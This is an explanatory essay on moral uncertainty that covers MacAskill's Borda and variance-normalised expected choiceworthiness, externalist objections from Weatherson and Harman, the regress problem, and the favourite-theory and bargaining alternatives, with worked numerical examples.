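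Flicking the switch wins with 0.50, against 0.40 for doing nothing and −0.90 for pushing. If the switch can go left or right with exactly the same effect, each way of flicking it still scores 0.50, but doing nothing rises to 0.60 and wins. The number of ways to flick a switch should not determine whether five people live. It does here because Sophie has 60 percent credence that doing nothing is better than flicking the switch and 40 percent that it is worse, so each extra way of flicking it adds 0.20 to the score for doing nothing.

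MacAskill fixes this by giving each option a size, which he calls a measure, so that the sizes add up to one. An option's score on each view is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. If the three original options each have size 1/3, the two ways of flicking the switch get 1/6 each. Flicking the switch then scores 0.167 and doing nothing scores 0.133, whether or not flicking is split into two options.

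This solves the problem of copies if we know the sizes, but equal thirds are an assumption, and the result depends on it. Suppose pushing the man has size 1/4 and the other two options have 3/8 each. Doing nothing then wins, by 0.125 to 0.100. Whether to flip the switch therefore depends on the size assigned to pushing the man, even though that option comes last either way.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, doubts that such sizes can be defined in any natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. He proposes a Condorcet method instead, and argues that it mostly escapes MacAskill's objection to other such methods. Under this method, the 59 percent view would again decide what to say about the novel, and the friend would be told that it was wonderful.

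## The dispute from the end of the interview to 2026

Every voting rule described so far, including Tarsney's, assumes that what people should do depends partly on their moral beliefs. Near the end of the interview, MacAskill named the main rival to his approach, the view that people ought to do what is actually right, whatever they believe. He and Galef quickly dismissed it because it doesn't help someone who is trying to find out what is right. But several philosophers defend it, usually under the name externalism, and their arguments deserve more attention than they got in the interview.

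### The case for simply doing what is right

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, asks whether moral risks are like ordinary ones. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle of syrup. She is fairly sure it is sweetener, but last week she kept arsenic in a similar bottle. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has read the relevant biology and philosophy and is fairly sure that eating steak is permissible. Suppose both women are correct. Weatherson thinks that Carla still does something seriously wrong if she uses the syrup, because for all she knows she is poisoning people. He thinks Martha's case is different because she knows what happens to the cow, and if killing it for food is permissible, her doubts do not make eating the steak wrong.

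Weatherson admits that this is not very intuitive. He argues, among other things, that we do not hedge in this way when only our own good is at stake. Suppose Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. The art is beautiful but he would not enjoy it, and he thinks there is a small chance that appreciating beauty makes a life go better even without enjoyment. Weatherson sees no mistake in going straight home. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the visit would take time Bob could spend on something he enjoys. If he had two equally long routes home and only one passed great buildings, they think he should take that one. This example removes the problem of lost time, though it still seems harsh to call Bob irrational for preferring the other route.

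Weatherson's other argument is about the motive for hedging. A person who gives up steak for the cow's sake cares about cows. Martha thinks cows probably do not matter in that way, so if she orders the tofu as a hedge, her motive is to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson finds this motive unattractive and calls it "moral fetishism", a term from the philosopher Michael Smith.

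Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that moral beliefs do not usually determine what a person should do. In her example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is the cure, but it poisons him. Anne is not to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral beliefs excused people in the same way, someone certain of a terrible moral view would not be to blame for acting on it. Harman thinks such people are to blame, though she acknowledges that this claim is controversial.

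One of Harman's examples is a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he is 10 percent sure that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If that wrong would be more than nine times as serious as breaking his promise, then under MacAskill's method he should break the promise. Harman thinks the daughter could reasonably resent this even if she understood his reasoning.

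Harman's view also has the advantage of applying to people who have no moral doubts. MacAskill's argument against Aristotle's defence of slavery depended on Aristotle being slightly unsure. According to Harman, a slaveholder should not beat a slave, because he knows that he would be beating a captive person, and that is wrong whatever he thinks of abolitionism.

### Two senses of "ought"

MacAskill and colleagues accept that in one sense people ought to do what is actually right, but argue that "ought" also has a second sense, which takes a person's moral doubts into account. In their example, Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole vial would restore her to half of her normal wellbeing, while giving it all to the chimpanzee would cure it completely. Splitting the drug equally would save both but leave each at slightly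 less than half of their normal wellbeing. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's wellbeing is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

| | Chimpanzees do not count (50%) | Chimpanzees count equally (50%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the woman | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | **73.5** |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, so Susan can be certain that it is not what she ought to do in the externalist's sense. But it is the only option that avoids the risk of a grave wrong, and either of the others seems reckless. She can conclude that she ought to split the drug without giving up either moral view, so this "ought" must differ in meaning from the externalist's.

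They strengthen the case by letting Susan pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining the view she will reach after long reflection. Buying it seems sensible. But the right act is to keep the $5 and treat the woman if only humans count, or the chimpanzee if chimpanzees count equally. So someone who does what is actually right never buys the letter.

It is hard to see what an externalist can say in favour of buying it, and this seems a bigger problem for the view than its failure to give advice.

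In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) replies to Weatherson by drawing the same distinction between two senses. The second sense matters because people are poor judges of when they are right. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people who said they were 98 percent certain were wrong about 30 percent of the time.

On motives, they answer that a decent person can care both about cows and about not doing wrong. Someone who did not care at all about doing wrong would have no reason to change on discovering that they had been doing it. They also point out that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free riding. But a person can be unsure which of these more specific values matter, or how much, so the problem of moral uncertainty arises even without fetishism.

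MacAskill and colleagues answer that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone from blame. Susan is blameless because she did her best to work out what was right, which a fanatic has not done. This answer covers most real villains, but not the father in Harman's example, who may have listened to the speeches carefully and in good faith. They leave open whether the calculation should use the credences a person has or the ones their evidence supports. Using the credences the evidence supports would help with the father's case if the speeches were poor evidence.

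### A rule for choosing the rule

The second sense of "ought" seems to lead to a regress. If someone unsure which moral theory is right needs a rule, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, then someone unsure about that rule seems to need another rule, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project.

MacAskill told Galef that he did not have a full answer. He suggested that something must be correct, whether or not you could know it. This is close to the view he had just dismissed, applied one level up. MacAskill and his colleagues acknowledge this in their 2020 book: "we have to go externalist somewhere". They hold people to the rules of rationality, even people who do not believe in those rules.

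They also doubt that anyone faces an endless regress. Perhaps a person could doubt the rule at any given level, but it does not follow that they could doubt the rules at every level at once, just as any ticket in a lottery could win but not all of them can. People also lose track after a few levels. A person can therefore go up until they reach a rule they have no doubts about, and follow it. This could be a rule they have never considered, so where they stop depends partly on how much philosophy they have read.

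Philip Trammell argued in 2021 that the regress may resolve itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, he shows that under moderately strong assumptions the competing rules come to agree about the options as one goes up the levels. For example, two equally credible moral theories might score an option at 10 and 2. One rule takes the average, 6. A more cautious rule goes halfway from the average to the lower score, which gives 4. Someone unsure between these rules can apply both again to the scores 6 and 4, which gives 5 and 4.5. As this repeats, the gap shrinks from 8 to 2, then to 0.5 and 0.125, and the scores approach 4.67, so the person doesn't need to know which rule is correct. But this works only if the rules give comparable scores, and someone who gives some credence to following the most likely theory may not have such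 scores.

Christian Tarsney accepts that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it. He argues that this rule should be a principle of rationality, roughly that people should act in line with their own beliefs about what they ought to do, and not the whole of morality. Both sides therefore agree that a rule can bind people who do not believe in it, but they disagree about whether morality is such a rule, and the regress does not settle that.

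### The 2020 book and its common scale

The unfinished book that MacAskill mentioned to Galef became *Moral Uncertainty*, which he wrote with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. They dedicated it to Derek Parfit, who had called the problem of comparing theories fatal. MacAskill had at first taken that problem as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness as a general method. The book ends up recommending an extended version of it, which uses as much information as each theory provides:

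1. If theories share a scale, keep their scores in proportion to one another.
2. If a theory has degrees of choiceworthiness but shares no scale with the others, rescale its scores so that they are as spread out as everyone else's.
3. If a theory only ranks the options, give them Borda scores and rescale those in the same way.
4. Multiply the results by the credence in each theory, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total.

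The measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. To rescale a score, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The book has an example with two equally credible theories and three options, to which the rescaled figures here are an addition:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 1 rescaled | Theory 2 rescaled | Average of rescaled scores |
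|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | **0.59** |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

For instance, Theory 1 has a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50, so B's rescaled score is (9 − 6.33) / 4.50 = 0.59. B is the clear winner after rescaling. On the original numbers, C would win by 50 to 49.5, but only because Theory 2 happens to use larger numbers. The Borda rule would give all three options the same score, because it doesn't account for B being a close second on both theories.

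MacAskill and colleagues chose the variance because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence on the decision. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so one can measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Galef's guest in October 2016, proved that this distance corresponds to the standard deviation.

When there are only two options, rescaling gives them scores of +1 and −1 under any theory that prefers one of them, whether that theory treats the difference as trivial or enormous. The scores no longer reflect the stakes, so the side with more credence wins again. The choice between steak and risotto avoids this problem because two views that differ only about animals can share a scale, but a utilitarian and a Kantian at a murderer's door may not share one. Rescaling over every conceivable option is as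 impractical as it was for the Borda rule, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand. The calculation also needs sizes for the options, which are no easier to justify than they were for the Borda rule.

They rescale all the theories together because combining them in stages can go wrong. Suppose a theory with 4/9 of the credence only ranks the options, in the order A, B, C. Two other theories share a scale. One, with 2/9, scores the options at 20, 10 and 0, and the other, with 3/9, scores them at 0, 10 and 20. If these two are combined first, they favour C with 5/9 of the credence, so C wins. If the person then loses all confidence in the theory that scores A at 20, the ranking theory has 4/7 of the credence and A wins, even though losing confidence in a theory that favours A should not help A. With a single rescaling, A wins both times.

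Tarsney showed them that the problem can return when a person is also unsure about the facts. They prefer to solve this by weighing factual and moral possibilities together in one calculation. But this applies expected value even to a moral theory that calls for more caution about risk, and they endorse the procedure only "very tentatively".

### Favourite theories and bargains

Following one's most credible theory would avoid all this arithmetic. The main objection is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. An official might have 98 percent confidence in prioritarianism and 2 percent in utilitarianism, but be unsure how much extra weight to give the worse off. If she divides the 98 percent evenly among 98 versions of prioritarianism, each gets 1 percent, and utilitarianism becomes her favourite theory. She would then have to follow it even where it is wrong according to all 98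 versions.

Treating the 98 versions as one theory would help her, but that requires a way to decide when two views are versions of the same theory. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the approach in 2014, counted views as different if they could ever disagree about what to do, which leads to the official's problem. Gustafsson gave up the approach in 2022 for another reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that it can recommend the same kind of self-defeating series of choices as the Borda rule.

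In bargaining approaches, an imaginary delegate represents each moral view in a negotiation. One version uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the option with the largest product of the delegates' gains over what they would get if the talks failed. If failure is worth 0 to both delegates in the example with Theory 1 and Theory 2, Option B wins with 9 × 90 = 810, while A and C each score 0. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten would multiply every product by ten and leave the winner unchanged, so the theories do not need a common scale.

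The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If failure means C, the delegate for Theory 2 will refuse B, because C is that theory's best outcome. If failure means A, the delegate for Theory 1 will refuse B for the same reason. If failure means tossing a coin between A and C, both should accept B, which gives them 9 and 90, while the coin gives them 5 and 50 on average. Two countries that cannot agree on a treaty carry on as before, but the equivalent for one person with two moral views is unclear. Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out a bargaining approach in detail and found it somewhat less prone to domination by unlikely theories with high stakes. They still tentatively preferred expected choiceworthiness.

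### MacAskill's later statements

In September 2018 MacAskill discussed with the Future of Life Institute how moral uncertainty bears on the values people should give to AI systems. He later applied his method to population ethics in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book about the interests of future generations. The total view values a new life at its wellbeing, w, while the critical-level view counts it as an improvement only if w is above some threshold. If someone gives each view 50 percent credence and the threshold is 10, the life is worth 0.5 × w + 0.5 × (w − 10) = w − 5, so the person should act as if the threshold were 5. MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion, with a low but positive threshold.

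That calculation assumes that a unit of wellbeing is worth the same on both views. Such assumptions were still in dispute when Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) published their Stanford Encyclopedia entry. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) thinks the method for comparing theories should come from their content, including the assumptions about the nature of morality behind them.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest instead that every moral theory places acts on one universal scale of choiceworthiness. If so, two theories could rank every act and every gamble the same way and still differ on how much it all matters. The encyclopedia entry raises the question of what evidence could favour one of these theories over the other. Without an answer, a person has no basis for dividing their credence between them, even though the division could change what they should do.

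In *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill doubted that most people will come to agree on the correct moral view and act on it. The essay presents trade and compromise between people with different values as another route to a good future. His doubt about moral agreement is relevant to his answer to Galef about moral credences, because if long reflection would lead two diners to different conclusions about animals, they are unsure about different things even when both have a credence of 10 percent.
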